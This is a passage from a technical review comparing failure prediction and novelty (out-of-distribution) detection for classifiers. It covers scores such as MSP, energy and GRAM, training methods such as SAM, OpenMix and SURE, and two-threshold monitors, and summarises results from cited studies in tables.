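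Bernhardt and colleagues tried to avoid this kind of confusion. They trained most of the networks five times and used the same architecture and regularisation for every score. They also used AUROC instead of AURC, so that ensembles would not gain simply from being more accurate. Measured by AUROC, ensembles had no consistent advantage across datasets. They repeated the comparison with two other architectures, leaving out three methods that needed too much compute to retrain, and again found no score that reliably beat the baseline.

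TrustScore uses the network's features to compare an image's distance to the nearest training image of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest one of any other class. It did well on some datasets but much worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the classes were less clearly separated in those features.

### Does the effect persist in recent work?

The most extreme example of novelty detectors worsening failure prediction comes from *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), which tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. The study also examined whether the detectors were simply picking out images that the classifier got wrong. For three of the scores, it reports how well each separated correctly classified images from misclassified ones, and each of those groups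 from novel images, as AUROCs in per cent.

| Score | Right from wrong answers | Right answers from novel images | Wrong answers from novel images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

KNN measures the distance to nearby training images in feature space, and GRAM uses statistics of the features at many layers. GRAM had the second-best average rank of the 21 detectors, but it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing. MSP was good at finding errors, partly because it often scored misclassified familiar images as low as novel ones, which also made it worse at detecting novelty.

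Krumpl and colleagues count GRAM's insensitivity to errors as a strength. They are right for a strict novelty detector, but GRAM would be useless for catching a mistake like the one with the half-hidden cat. A method can therefore detect novelty well without being able to predict failures at all.

The study also found that a more accurate network does not necessarily make novelty detection easier. Averaged over all the detectors, performance rose with network accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then declined slightly. Both trends are weak, with rank correlations of 0.38 and −0.08, but individual networks can differ widely. A network trained with a recent recipe called TorchVision 2 reached 80.9% accuracy with an average novelty AUROC of 74%, while a conventionally trained one reached 75.9% accuracy with an average of 89%.

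The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in novelty AUROC, beyond what either contributed separately. ReAct, for example, relies on patterns of feature values that newer training methods change. Krumpl and colleagues did not run this analysis for failure prediction, but ReAct's losses on CIFAR varied widely, which suggests that pairing matters there too.

A training method can worsen both failure prediction and novelty detection. Mixup worsened failure prediction on CIFAR-10, and the network trained with it had an average novelty AUROC of 84%, compared with 89% for the conventionally trained network.

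Most of these networks are ResNet-50s, so their results are weak evidence about large pretrained models. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the most similar. The similarities serve as logits. CLIP did not learn from a labelled training set for each task, so "familiar" has a looser meaning here. A picture counts as familiar if its class is on the list of options.

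The figures below are AUROCs for failure prediction, in per cent. All the scores rank the same answers from the same version of CLIP, so the differences again come only from the ranking. Maximum concept matching (MCM) is a novelty score designed for models like CLIP.

| Score | Average of ten datasets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.20 | 81.00 |
| MCM | 72.52 | 69.73 |
| Maximum logit | 64.99 | 65.95 |
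| Energy | 59.44 | 61.61 |

Energy lost 23 points on average across the ten datasets and 19 on ImageNet, compared with 3 to 8 in the CIFAR experiments. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, its AUROC was 49%, against 87% for MSP. On photographs of aircraft models, its AUROC was 45%, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

The loss may be larger because some pictures resemble all the phrases more than other pictures do. This would raise all of a picture's similarities together, which changes energy and the maximum logit but not MSP. If this general resemblance varies a lot between pictures and has little to do with whether the answer is right, it would outweigh the useful part of those two scores.

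Features can still help find CLIP's errors when combined with MSP. Dong and colleagues used a second vision model to measure how closely a picture resembled the average of 16 labelled examples from the class that CLIP had chosen. This score reached an AUROC of 77% by itself, below MSP's 82%, but adding the two gave 87%. Unlike a general novelty score, it measures whether the picture fits the class CLIP chose, so a picture of a dog that CLIP labels "seaplane" should score low even though dogs are familiar.

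The losses are smaller in video classifiers. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, trained networks to recognise human actions from video combined with optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. On three of their four datasets, maximum logit and energy had AUROCs 2.6 to 7.2 points below MSP's. The largest gap was on Kinetics-600, where MSP reached 87.3% and energy 80.1%. The exception was EPIC-Kitchens, a set of cooking videos filmed from the cook's point of view, where maximum logit reached 76.9%, energy 76.7% and MSP 76.5%. The novelty scores did no worse than MSP there, but their lead is too small to show that they are better.

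A2D, a training method for novelty detection, is a more interesting exception. With video and optical flow, it raised the AUROC of failure prediction by 0.5 to 1.5 points on all four datasets, though it improved AURC on only two. When the researchers added audio or replaced one of the inputs with it, A2D had a lower AUROC than ordinary training in all three combinations. The largest drop was 5 points, on video with audio.

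## Can novelty stand in for error, or error for novelty?

Novelty and error are not reliable substitutes for each other. A perfect novelty detector would accept every mistake a classifier makes on familiar inputs, and a perfect error detector would accept any novel input the classifier labelled correctly. Some engineers argue that a monitor should be judged by how well it detects errors, because novelty was only ever a proxy for them. Others accept novelty detection as a goal but argue that a classifier's confidence and features are the wrong tools for it.

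### The case for judging monitors by errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right. They want a monitor to reject all other inputs, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. This task covers novel inputs as well as familiar ones, so it is broader than failure prediction in the strict sense. In their view, engineers adopted novelty detection as a proxy because they assumed that a network can handle all inputs that resemble its training data and no others.

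That assumption can fail in two ways. The network may answer a novel input correctly, as with the ink drawing of a cat, and rejecting that answer makes the system less useful. It may also get a familiar input wrong, as with the half-hidden cat, and the system is less safe if it accepts the answer. The first mismatch can't arise for new classes, such as the fox, because every available answer is wrong.

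To measure the mismatches, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the true labels to decide which images were novel. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine novel ones: three with new classes, three with appearance shifts such as blur, and three with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network. They tested each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 tests. In at least half of the tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share under appearance shifts and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

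The 7% depends on how many novel images the test contains, because every image from a new class counts as an error that the detector catches. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs. A perfect novelty detector catches 95% of the errors if half of all inputs belong to new classes, but only 17% if one in a hundred does. These experiments probably understate the problem for a system that rarely receives inputs from new classes.

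Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the target is errors or novel images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest box around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside it. Outside-the-Box caught a clearly larger share of errors than the other monitors, but it had no such lead in catching novel images.

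Whether a monitor targets novelty or error affects how an engineer should build it. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. A novelty detector should accept those images because the network was trained on them, but an error detector should not treat them as examples of safe inputs. Leaving misclassified training images out when fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box raised the share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

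### How the softmax baseline fared

Jaeger and colleagues similarly complain that researchers usually present novelty detection as a way to stop classifiers from failing silently, but then test whether a method can separate one dataset from another. This test is a surrogate for the stated purpose, and it rewards a method for accepting familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues make an exception for anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier and no labels, so there are only outliers to detect.

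Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, FD-Shifts, uses AURC to compare scores from four research fields on six image datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides. The tests cover familiar images, unseen varieties of known classes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, and new classes. In the new-class tests, they leave out the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong, because penalising a score for accepting them would obscure how well it detects new classes.

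The table shows their AURC results, in per cent, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction. For the second row, the classifier learned broader groups, each with one member held out of training.

| Test images | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
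|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Unseen members of known groups | 7.0 | 8.6 | 15.8 |
| Corrupted | 6.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 21.9 |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6 | 45.2 | 47.0 |

The figures for new classes are high because every novel image counts as an error. The novelty scores do slightly better than MSP on these classes, except for Mahalanobis distance on house numbers, and worse than MSP everywhere else. More generally, the best or nearly best score on familiar images and appearance shifts was always MSP or a version of it averaged over 50 runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. No other method beat MSP across the whole range.

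The finer rankings are less certain. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, which Jaeger co-wrote, argues that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Replacing it with AUGRC substantially changed the ranking of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

### The same picture, a different classifier

Averly and Chao, in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also define the inputs to reject as those the deployed classifier gets wrong, and they show how much this depends on the classifier. ImageNet-R contains images of ImageNet's objects in other styles, such as drawings. A standard ResNet-50 labelled 36% of these images correctly, a CLIP model of similar design 61%, and a larger CLIP model 88%. The same drawing may therefore be one to accept with one classifier and reject with another.

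On ImageNet-R, the smaller CLIP model would score worse than ResNet-50 at detecting novelty, although it classified far more of the images correctly. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, MSP accepted 92% of ImageNet-R for CLIP and 72% for ResNet-50. But accepting every image would also be a mistake. CLIP was right about only 61% of them, so MSP accepted at least 31% of the images despite a wrong label.

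Averly and Chao found that MSP was the best of five scores at detecting errors on familiar images, whichever network they used. It was also generally the best at separating right answers from wrong ones under appearance shift. No score was consistently best on new classes.

Averly and Chao also changed how the threshold is set for new classes. Novelty tests usually require a detector to accept 95% of all familiar images, including those the classifier gets wrong. They required it to accept 95% of only the images the classifier gets right. These tend to score higher, so the threshold rises and more novel images fall below it. All five scores then detected more new-class images. MSP improved the most and roughly matched the more advanced scores.

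This suggests that part of the apparent advantage of novelty scores comes from accepting the classifier's mistakes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) reached the same conclusion in *ImageNet-OOD*, using 31,807 images from 637 new classes, chosen to look as much like ImageNet's own photographs as possible. Across nine scores and 13 networks, the newer scores detected these classes barely better than MSP. Their gains on earlier benchmarks came from scoring misclassified familiar images higher, not from scoring novel images lower. The ResNet-50 results from Krumpl and colleagues, in which MSP trailed GRAM only on wrong answers, fit this explanation.

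### The opposite complaint

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, by Li and colleagues, defends novelty detection as a goal but objects to doing it with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Such a classifier learns what distinguishes its classes from one another, so a cat-dog classifier may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane has some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, with confidence indistinguishable from its confidence on real trucks.

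Logit-based scores can fail in two ways. First, familiar images may be hard to label. Many ImageNet photographs contain several of the dataset's objects, so a classifier has good reason to be uncertain about the label. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, logit-based scores reached an AUROC of only about 60%. Second, a classifier may confidently give a novel image a wrong label. On close-up pictures of striped patterns, the scores did about as well as guessing. Across 14 networks and three novel datasets, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of novel ones. Larger networks did better, but a very large vision transformer still accepted 56% of images from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, compared with 77% for ResNet-50.

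Scores based on features also have two weaknesses. The network may not have learned the features that distinguish novel inputs, as when the classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks could not separate cats from dogs. Or it may have learned them along with many irrelevant features that obscure them. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or "oracle", to tell familiar images from novel ones by their features, with the correct answers supplied. They attributed its remaining errors to missing features. They then used both sets of images to pick out the most useful directions in feature space. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to those directions improved its AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

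An engineer can't choose these directions in advance, because they depend on the novel inputs. The best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made the same network worse at detecting textures and photographs of wildlife. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings, including documents and text. A linear reader trained on examples of the novel class reached AUROCs of 87% to 100%. No detector without such examples matched it, though in some settings the best came within about 5 points.

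Li and colleagues go too far in calling the oracle's remaining error irreducible. The oracle is a linear classifier on the last layer's features, so its errors don't show that a nonlinear classifier, or one with access to earlier layers, would fail too. The evidence that irrelevant features hurt detection is stronger, because it shows that detectors fail to use information known to be present.

One of their examples also shows how the two camps judge the same result differently. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At a threshold that kept 95% of familiar examples, MSP also accepted 96% of examples from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to detect novelty. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model can label its examples correctly, and Guérin and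 colleagues' standard treats accepting an example as a mistake only if the model labels it incorrectly.

### Why generative models do not settle the matter

A generative model learns the density of the training data, $p(x)$, without labels. Li and colleagues argue that it too estimates the wrong quantity for detecting novelty, because the density ratio also depends on the novel inputs.

They give an example in which familiar inputs are normally distributed around 0 and novel ones around 2, both with variance 1. An accurate model of the familiar data is centred at 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same novelty score, although novel inputs are much more common at 2. A model centred far to the left describes the familiar data badly but ranks inputs in the best possible order for this task, because the further right an input lies, the more likely it is to be novel. The accurate model has an AUROC of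 about 86%, and the inaccurate one about 92%.

However, the bad model scores higher only because the novel inputs lie on the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would fall to about 8%, while the accurate model would still reach 86%. The example shows that $p(x)$ is not the best score when the novel inputs are known, but it is not a good reason to abandon $p(x)$ when they are unknown.

A second problem is deciding how much detail the model should represent. Suppose half the training photographs show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds. A model that tracks the frequency of each breed would assign a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat. Those probabilities are accurate, but they don't help detect a novel image such as an aeroplane. Li and colleagues conclude that the right level of detail depends on what the user means by novel.

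Their experiments support the general point that modelling familiar data better does not guarantee better novelty detection. When they deliberately worsened a statistical model's fit to the features of ImageNet photographs, its detection of new classes steadily improved. A diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, was reasonably good at separating ImageNet from wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

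### What counts as an error, and what counts as novel

Whether an answer is an error depends on the task and the set of labels. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a picture of a cat. Both answers are wrong if the labels are "dog" and "vehicle", but renaming the "dog" label "animal" makes that answer right without changing the network or the picture. The claim that no answer can be right for a new class therefore holds only once someone has fixed the labels. If a photograph shows several objects but has only one official label, the classifier can also be marked wrong for correctly naming one of the others.

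Novelty is relative to a training set, and people have to decide where that set's distribution ends. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38%, and novelty doesn't obviously begin at any one step. They suggest that if a definition is needed, a set of images could count as novel when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This effectively defines novelty by error, and it applies only to sets of images, not to individual images.

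Researchers who monitor deployed models over time also judge shifts by their effect on performance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) calls a shift harmful only if the model performs excessively worse than under normal conditions because of it. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors for also raising alarms when performance has not suffered.

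New classes also need careful checking, even though they seem to offer a clearer boundary. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours selecting classes for ImageNet-OOD by hand, and they excluded violas because people can hardly tell them from violins, which are in ImageNet. A mistake in choosing classes can reverse a result. Balachandran describes a document benchmark in which memos were supposed to be novel, although the network had trained on them. One detector had an AUROC of 33% because it scored the memos as more familiar than the supposedly familiar test documents. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91%.

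Error is therefore the firmer standard once a task and its labels are fixed.

### When each is the right target

When a system must avoid acting on a classifier's wrong answers, its monitor should be judged by how well it detects those errors, on both novel and familiar inputs. Most of the safety applications that researchers use to motivate novelty detection are of this kind. In these applications, novelty matters only as evidence that an answer may be wrong.

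Novelty is the right target when someone wants the unfamiliar inputs themselves. Yang and colleagues mention collecting data and teaching a classifier new classes over time. A biologist looking for unknown species in wildlife photographs, for example, would want to see a new animal but not every blurred deer that the classifier mistook for an elk, and an error detector would flag both. Novelty is also the only available target when there is no classifier to make errors, as in the anomaly detection that Jaeger and colleagues exempt.

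A novelty detector may sometimes catch more errors than a monitor designed to detect them. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, by Dario, Chenevier and colleagues including Guérin (2026), compared the two on a network that finds runways in images of a landing approach. The novelty monitor checked four simple properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges. The scope monitor, designed to detect errors, checked whether the network's internal values fell within the range seen in correct detections.

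On ordinary test images, the network was wrong 20% of the time, and each monitor caught about a fifth of the errors. The novelty monitor wrongly rejected 15% of all images and the scope monitor 7%, so the scope monitor was clearly better at detecting errors. Together they caught 35% of the errors, because each caught some that the other missed.

On images with mild random noise, the network was wrong 32% of the time. The novelty monitor caught every error, but it also rejected almost every image that the network got right. The scope monitor caught 12% of the errors. With strong noise, the network was wrong 82% of the time, so rejecting everything was much more reasonable. The scope monitor then caught only 6% of the errors, because the noise had also disturbed the internal values it depended on.

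## Can one system do both tasks well?

Current methods cause part of the conflict between failure prediction and novelty detection, since some ways of training a network improve both. The tasks themselves also conflict, since even perfect scores for the two would rank inputs differently. Researchers have therefore tried better training, single scores that combine two signals, and systems with two separate scores. All three have reduced the conflict, but the gains are often small, and some come from how the researchers measured them.

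### Training that helps both

Training adjusts a network's weights until its loss, a measure of its mistakes on the training data, is low. Many settings of the weights achieve this. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, while in a sharp one they can turn right answers into wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues expected flat minima to help failure prediction because an answer that stays the same under such changes should have a wide margin over the alternatives. They had also noticed that failure prediction got worse late in ordinary training, while accuracy was still rising.

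Their method combines sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) with stochastic weight averaging (SWA). SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, calculates the weight update there, and applies it to the original weights. SWA averages the weights from several points late in training. With ResNet110, the combination raised the AUROC for failure prediction from 90.1% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 84.9% to 87.4% on CIFAR-100, with no loss of accuracy. It also largely eliminated the late decline.

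The results for novelty detection were mixed. With MSP as the score, AUROC rose by 3 to 4 points on all three CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-100 it rose by 3.6 points with WideResNet but fell by 1.3 with ResNet110 and 5.5 with DenseNet. Using energy as the score mostly avoided these drops. It worked better on the flat network than on the ordinary one in five of the six cases and lost only a point in the sixth. An engineer who uses MSP to detect errors and energy to detect novelty can therefore usually improve both by changing the training.

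Zhu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect this. Flatness tightens a bound on the classifier's error on new data, so the classifier should be closer to the ideal one. From this they infer that both MSP and energy should improve. The inference about energy is weak, because the bound concerns wrong labels, not how common an input is.

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used outliers to improve failure prediction, which outlier exposure had failed to do. It gives the network an extra "none of these" class and trains it on blends of outliers and familiar images. A blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier gets a label of 70% "cat" and 30% "none of these". The confidence score is still the highest probability among the original classes.

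OpenMix needs both the extra class and the blending. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the extra class alone raised the AUROC for failure prediction by 1 point. Blending alone, with the outlier's share of the label spread evenly over the ten real classes, lowered it by 3. Together they raised it by 2. The researchers think the extra class does less without blending because unblended outliers look too different from the images that a classifier gets wrong. Even random noise worked as a source of outliers, though less well than real pictures, so part of the benefit probably comes from training on ambiguous images rather than from knowledge of other objects.

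OpenMix also improved novelty detection, but much less than outlier exposure. With a threshold that kept 95% of familiar images, ResNet110 let through 52% of novel images after ordinary training, 40% after OpenMix and 5% after outlier exposure. Flat-minima training, which uses no outliers, also reached 40%. OpenMix and flat-minima training work well together for failure prediction. With a threshold that kept 95% of correct answers, the network let through 39% of errors after flat-minima training alone and 30% when OpenMix was added.

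### One score from two signals

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, left the network alone and changed the score. Their method, SIRC, combines MSP with a second score, $S_2$, computed from the features. One choice for $S_2$ is the residual, which measures how far the features lie outside the main directions in which the training data vary, with the sign reversed so that low values indicate novelty. The combined score is

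$$C = -(1 - \text{MSP})\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right).$$

The first factor is the classifier's uncertainty about its answer, and the second increases that uncertainty if the features are unusual. Xia and Bouganis set $a$ to three standard deviations below the average $S_2$ of familiar inputs, and $b$ to one divided by the standard deviation.

Suppose an input has an MSP of 0.9. If its $S_2$ is average, the second factor is 1.05 and the score is about −0.11. If its $S_2$ is five standard deviations below average, the second factor is 8.4 and the score is −0.84, the same as for an input with an average $S_2$ and an MSP of 0.20. The second factor hardly varies among ordinary familiar inputs, so SIRC ranks them almost exactly as MSP does.

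Unusual features are less able to outweigh very high confidence. With an MSP of 0.9999, the same unusual features give a score of −0.0008, still better than the score of an average input with an MSP of 0.999. The product rule, by contrast, would give the first input a low score if it were almost certainly novel.

Xia and Bouganis tested SIRC on a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes. At a threshold that kept 95% of right answers, MSP let through 43% of novel images, while Energy and SIRC with the residual each let through 35%. Energy's AUROC for failure prediction was 8 points lower than MSP's, but SIRC's was less than 0.2 points lower.

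Most of SIRC's gain came from far novelty. It let through 11% of random-noise images, compared with 57% for MSP, and 20% of texture images, compared with 37% for MSP. Both methods let through 60% of images from new classes chosen to resemble the familiar ones.

A useless second score also did little harm to SIRC's results. On colonoscopy images, the residual alone did worse than guessing. ViM, a detector that adds the residual to energy, let through 45% of these images, compared with 14% for energy alone. SIRC let through 27%, about the same as MSP.

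Shin and Kim studied what information the features add to MSP. A feature score used alone did 5.6 points better at failure prediction when it compared an input with the class the network had chosen instead of with all the training images. When they combined the score with MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points, because MSP already contained most of the same information. The remaining useful information lay outside the features' main directions of variation. Their method, CANARY, therefore removes those directions, measures the distance to correctly classified training images of the chosen class, and combines the result with MSP.

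CANARY improves failure prediction only slightly. Averaged over 77 sets of corrupted or unusual images, it raised the AUROC from 85.4% to 85.5% on a vision transformer and from 83.2% to 84.1% on EfficientNet-B4, a network for which MSP works less well. SIRC with the residual lowered the AUROC by 0.7 points on the transformer, so although it does almost no harm on familiar images, it can reduce performance when the images' appearance shifts. All these images show classes the networks were trained on, so the tests do not measure whether CANARY can detect new ones. CANARY also cannot catch an input whose features are typical of the wrong class.

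### Two scores and two thresholds

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li and colleagues argue that a single score can hardly separate right answers from both errors and novel inputs. Their system accepts an answer only if a novelty score and an error score each reach their own threshold. This rule is rougher than the product rule, but it lets an engineer use the best available score for each task.

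They measure such a system on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs, where every accepted novel input counts as a mistake. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. Recall is the number of right answers accepted, divided by the number of familiar inputs. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted} + \text{all familiar inputs}}.$$

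Suppose a system sees 100 familiar and 100 novel pictures, and accepts 60 right answers, 10 wrong answers to familiar pictures and 20 answers to novel ones. Its precision is 67% (60 of 90 accepted answers), its recall is 60% (60 of 100 familiar pictures) and its F1 is 63%. Even a perfect monitor can't reach an F1 of 100% unless the classifier makes no errors on familiar pictures. If the classifier is right on 77% of them, the maximum F1 is about 87%.

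Double-scoring F1 (DS-F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. Double-scoring AURC (DS-AURC) takes the lowest error rate among accepted answers that any pair of thresholds achieves at each share of familiar inputs accepted, then averages these rates over all shares.

The table gives F1 results, in per cent, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. The middle columns are for each score alone, and the last two are for that score combined with MSP.

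| Score | Alone, near | Alone, far | With MSP, near | With MSP, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.42 | 57.03 | 67.42 | 57.03 |
| Energy | 66.62 | 57.41 | 67.42 | 57.76 |
| ReAct | 66.32 | 58.03 | 67.43 | 58.44 |
| KNN | 67.10 | 57.47 | 67.67 | 58.26 |
| ViM | 59.91 | 55.07 | 67.46 | 58.94 |
| GRAM | 53.23 | 46.09 | 67.42 | 59.16 |

Adding the best second score to MSP gains only 0.25 points on near novelty but 2.13 on far novelty. DS-AURC also improves more on far novelty. Adding KNN lowers it from 20.2% to 19.7% on near novelty, while adding GRAM lowers it from 36.8% to 31.3% on far novelty. GRAM is the worst of these scores alone but improves MSP the most on far novelty, so a second score can be useful because it differs from the first, even if it is poor by itself.

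MSP detected near and far novelty almost equally well, with an AUROC of 81% for near and 79% for far. F1 was lower on far novelty, probably mostly because F1 also depends on how many novel images are in the mixture.

### How much of the gain is real?

The metrics guarantee the consistent advantage of two scores that Li and colleagues present as evidence for their approach. Setting the second threshold low enough to accept everything turns a two-score system into a one-score system, so the best pair of thresholds can never do worse than the best single one. Li and colleagues also chose the thresholds using the test answers, which an engineer would not have. Tuning a second threshold on those answers could produce a slight gain even if the second score were uninformative, so the 0.25-point gain on near novelty means little.

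Some of the reported figures also break the guarantee. The rule requires both scores to pass, so swapping their roles should not change the result. Yet DS-F1 on near novelty is 67.46 with ViM as the novelty score and MSP as the error score, and 47.25 with the roles swapped. The second figure is far below the 67.42 that MSP achieves alone. Li and colleagues conclude that ViM is a poor error score, but their published rule would allow a poor score to be ignored. Their calculation must have departed from that rule, which is another reason not to rely on small differences.

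A test is fairer when the thresholds are fixed beforehand. Li and colleagues chose theirs on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then tested the system on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits, using ReAct as the novelty score.

| Score | F1, thresholds fixed beforehand | F1, thresholds chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

Two scores still did better than one, by 1.1 points. But the system lost 5.9 points because its thresholds did not suit the new mixture, so choosing good thresholds mattered more than adding a score. The best MSP threshold for the two-score system was 0.93 on the first mixture and 0.37 on the second. These results come from only one experiment with one novelty score. The engineer would also still need some novel images to set the thresholds.

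### A recipe for errors that harmed novelty detection

Training can also produce the reverse trade-off, improving failure prediction but worsening novelty detection. *SURE* (2024) combined several training techniques, including SAM, SWA and a form of mixup, and reported better failure prediction than OpenMix on almost every measure, without using outliers. Li and colleagues tested it on both tasks and then developed a revised version, SURE+. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, in per cent, with MSP as the only score.

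| Measure | Ordinary training | SURE | SURE+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 77.32 | 80.55 | 81.66 |
| AURC for failure prediction | 6.16 | 4.46 | 3.94 |
| AUROC, near novelty | 80.82 | 79.23 | 82.06 |
| AUROC, far novelty | 79.31 | 74.24 | 82.95 |
| F1, near novelty | 67.42 | 68.07 | 70.67 |
| F1, far novelty | 57.03 | 53.09 | 61.35 |

SURE made the classifier more accurate and improved its ranking of errors, but it lowered the AUROC for far novelty by 5 points. F1 still rose on near novelty, because better answers to familiar images outweighed slightly worse detection. On far novelty, F1 fell because the drop in detection outweighed those gains. Adding KNN to the SURE network as a second score recovered most of that loss, raising F1 on far novelty to 57.26, close to the result of ordinary training with MSP.

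SURE+ improved both tasks with a single score, which is the clearest evidence that the conflict depends partly on training. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the gain in failure prediction, because excess AURC, which corrects for accuracy, also fell, from about 3.4% with ordinary training to about 2.4% with SURE and 2.1% with SURE+.

To make SURE+, Li and colleagues removed a loss that trains the network to rank its own errors and an output layer based on the angle between feature vectors. These two changes raised F1 on far novelty from 53.09 to 57.56. The other large gain, of 4.3 points, came from also training on images blended with pictures of textures. One of the four far test sets consists of textures, so the network may have trained on images similar to those in that set. Adding KNN or GRAM to SURE+ raised its F1 on far novelty by another 3 points but did not improve it on near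 novelty.

The trade-off did not appear on ImageNet. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 ViT-L/16, a large pretrained vision transformer, and again measured F1 with MSP alone. F1 on near and far novelty was 75.42 and 84.38 after ordinary fine-tuning, 76.62 and 85.44 with SURE, and 77.10 and 86.15 with SURE+. SURE may therefore harm novelty detection only in smaller networks trained from scratch, though one large model is not enough to establish that.

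A second score sometimes helped more on near novelty than on far novelty. On the ordinarily fine-tuned DINOv3 model, adding ReAct raised F1 by 1.4 points on near novelty and 1.0 on far novelty. On DeiT-B, a smaller transformer, the best second score added only 0.15 points on near novelty and 0.55 on far. The best combination overall was SURE+ with ReAct on DINOv3, with an F1 of 78.01 on near novelty and 87.13 on far.

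### Different information in the two signals

A test on medical data gives stronger evidence for using two scores, because the thresholds were set using only familiar inputs. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a network to label short recordings of the brain's electrical activity as normal or abnormal. They made a novel copy of each test recording by changing its sampling rate, so that the network received an unnaturally smooth signal. This is an appearance shift, and they counted an answer as right if it matched the original label.

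They used MSP to find doubtful answers and a score called SITN to find novel recordings. SITN comes from a separate generative model trained on the recordings without their labels. They set the SITN threshold to reject about 1% of familiar recordings and the MSP threshold to reject answers with less than a 60% estimated chance of being right.

| Monitor | Familiar only: accepted | Familiar only: accuracy | Mixed: accepted | Mixed: accuracy |
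|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| MSP | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Both | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

The network was right on only about 55% of the novel recordings, close to chance for two labels, but MSP accepted about 90% of them. SITN rejected almost all of the novel recordings but removed few of the errors on familiar ones. With both monitors, accuracy on the mixture was as high as on familiar recordings alone.

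SITN detected this change unusually well, with an AUROC of 99%. Its AUROC was only 60% when Bomatter and Gouk instead filtered out a narrow band of slow activity, so a two-score system would protect much less against that change.

Among familiar recordings, accuracy generally rose with MSP, except at the highest confidence, where it dropped. SITN did little to predict accuracy on these recordings, although the network did worse on the 1% that SITN ranked as most unusual. Better training can improve both failure prediction and novelty detection, but an answer's uncertainty and an input's unfamiliarity are still different pieces of information.

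## What does perceptual reality monitoring ask of a monitor?

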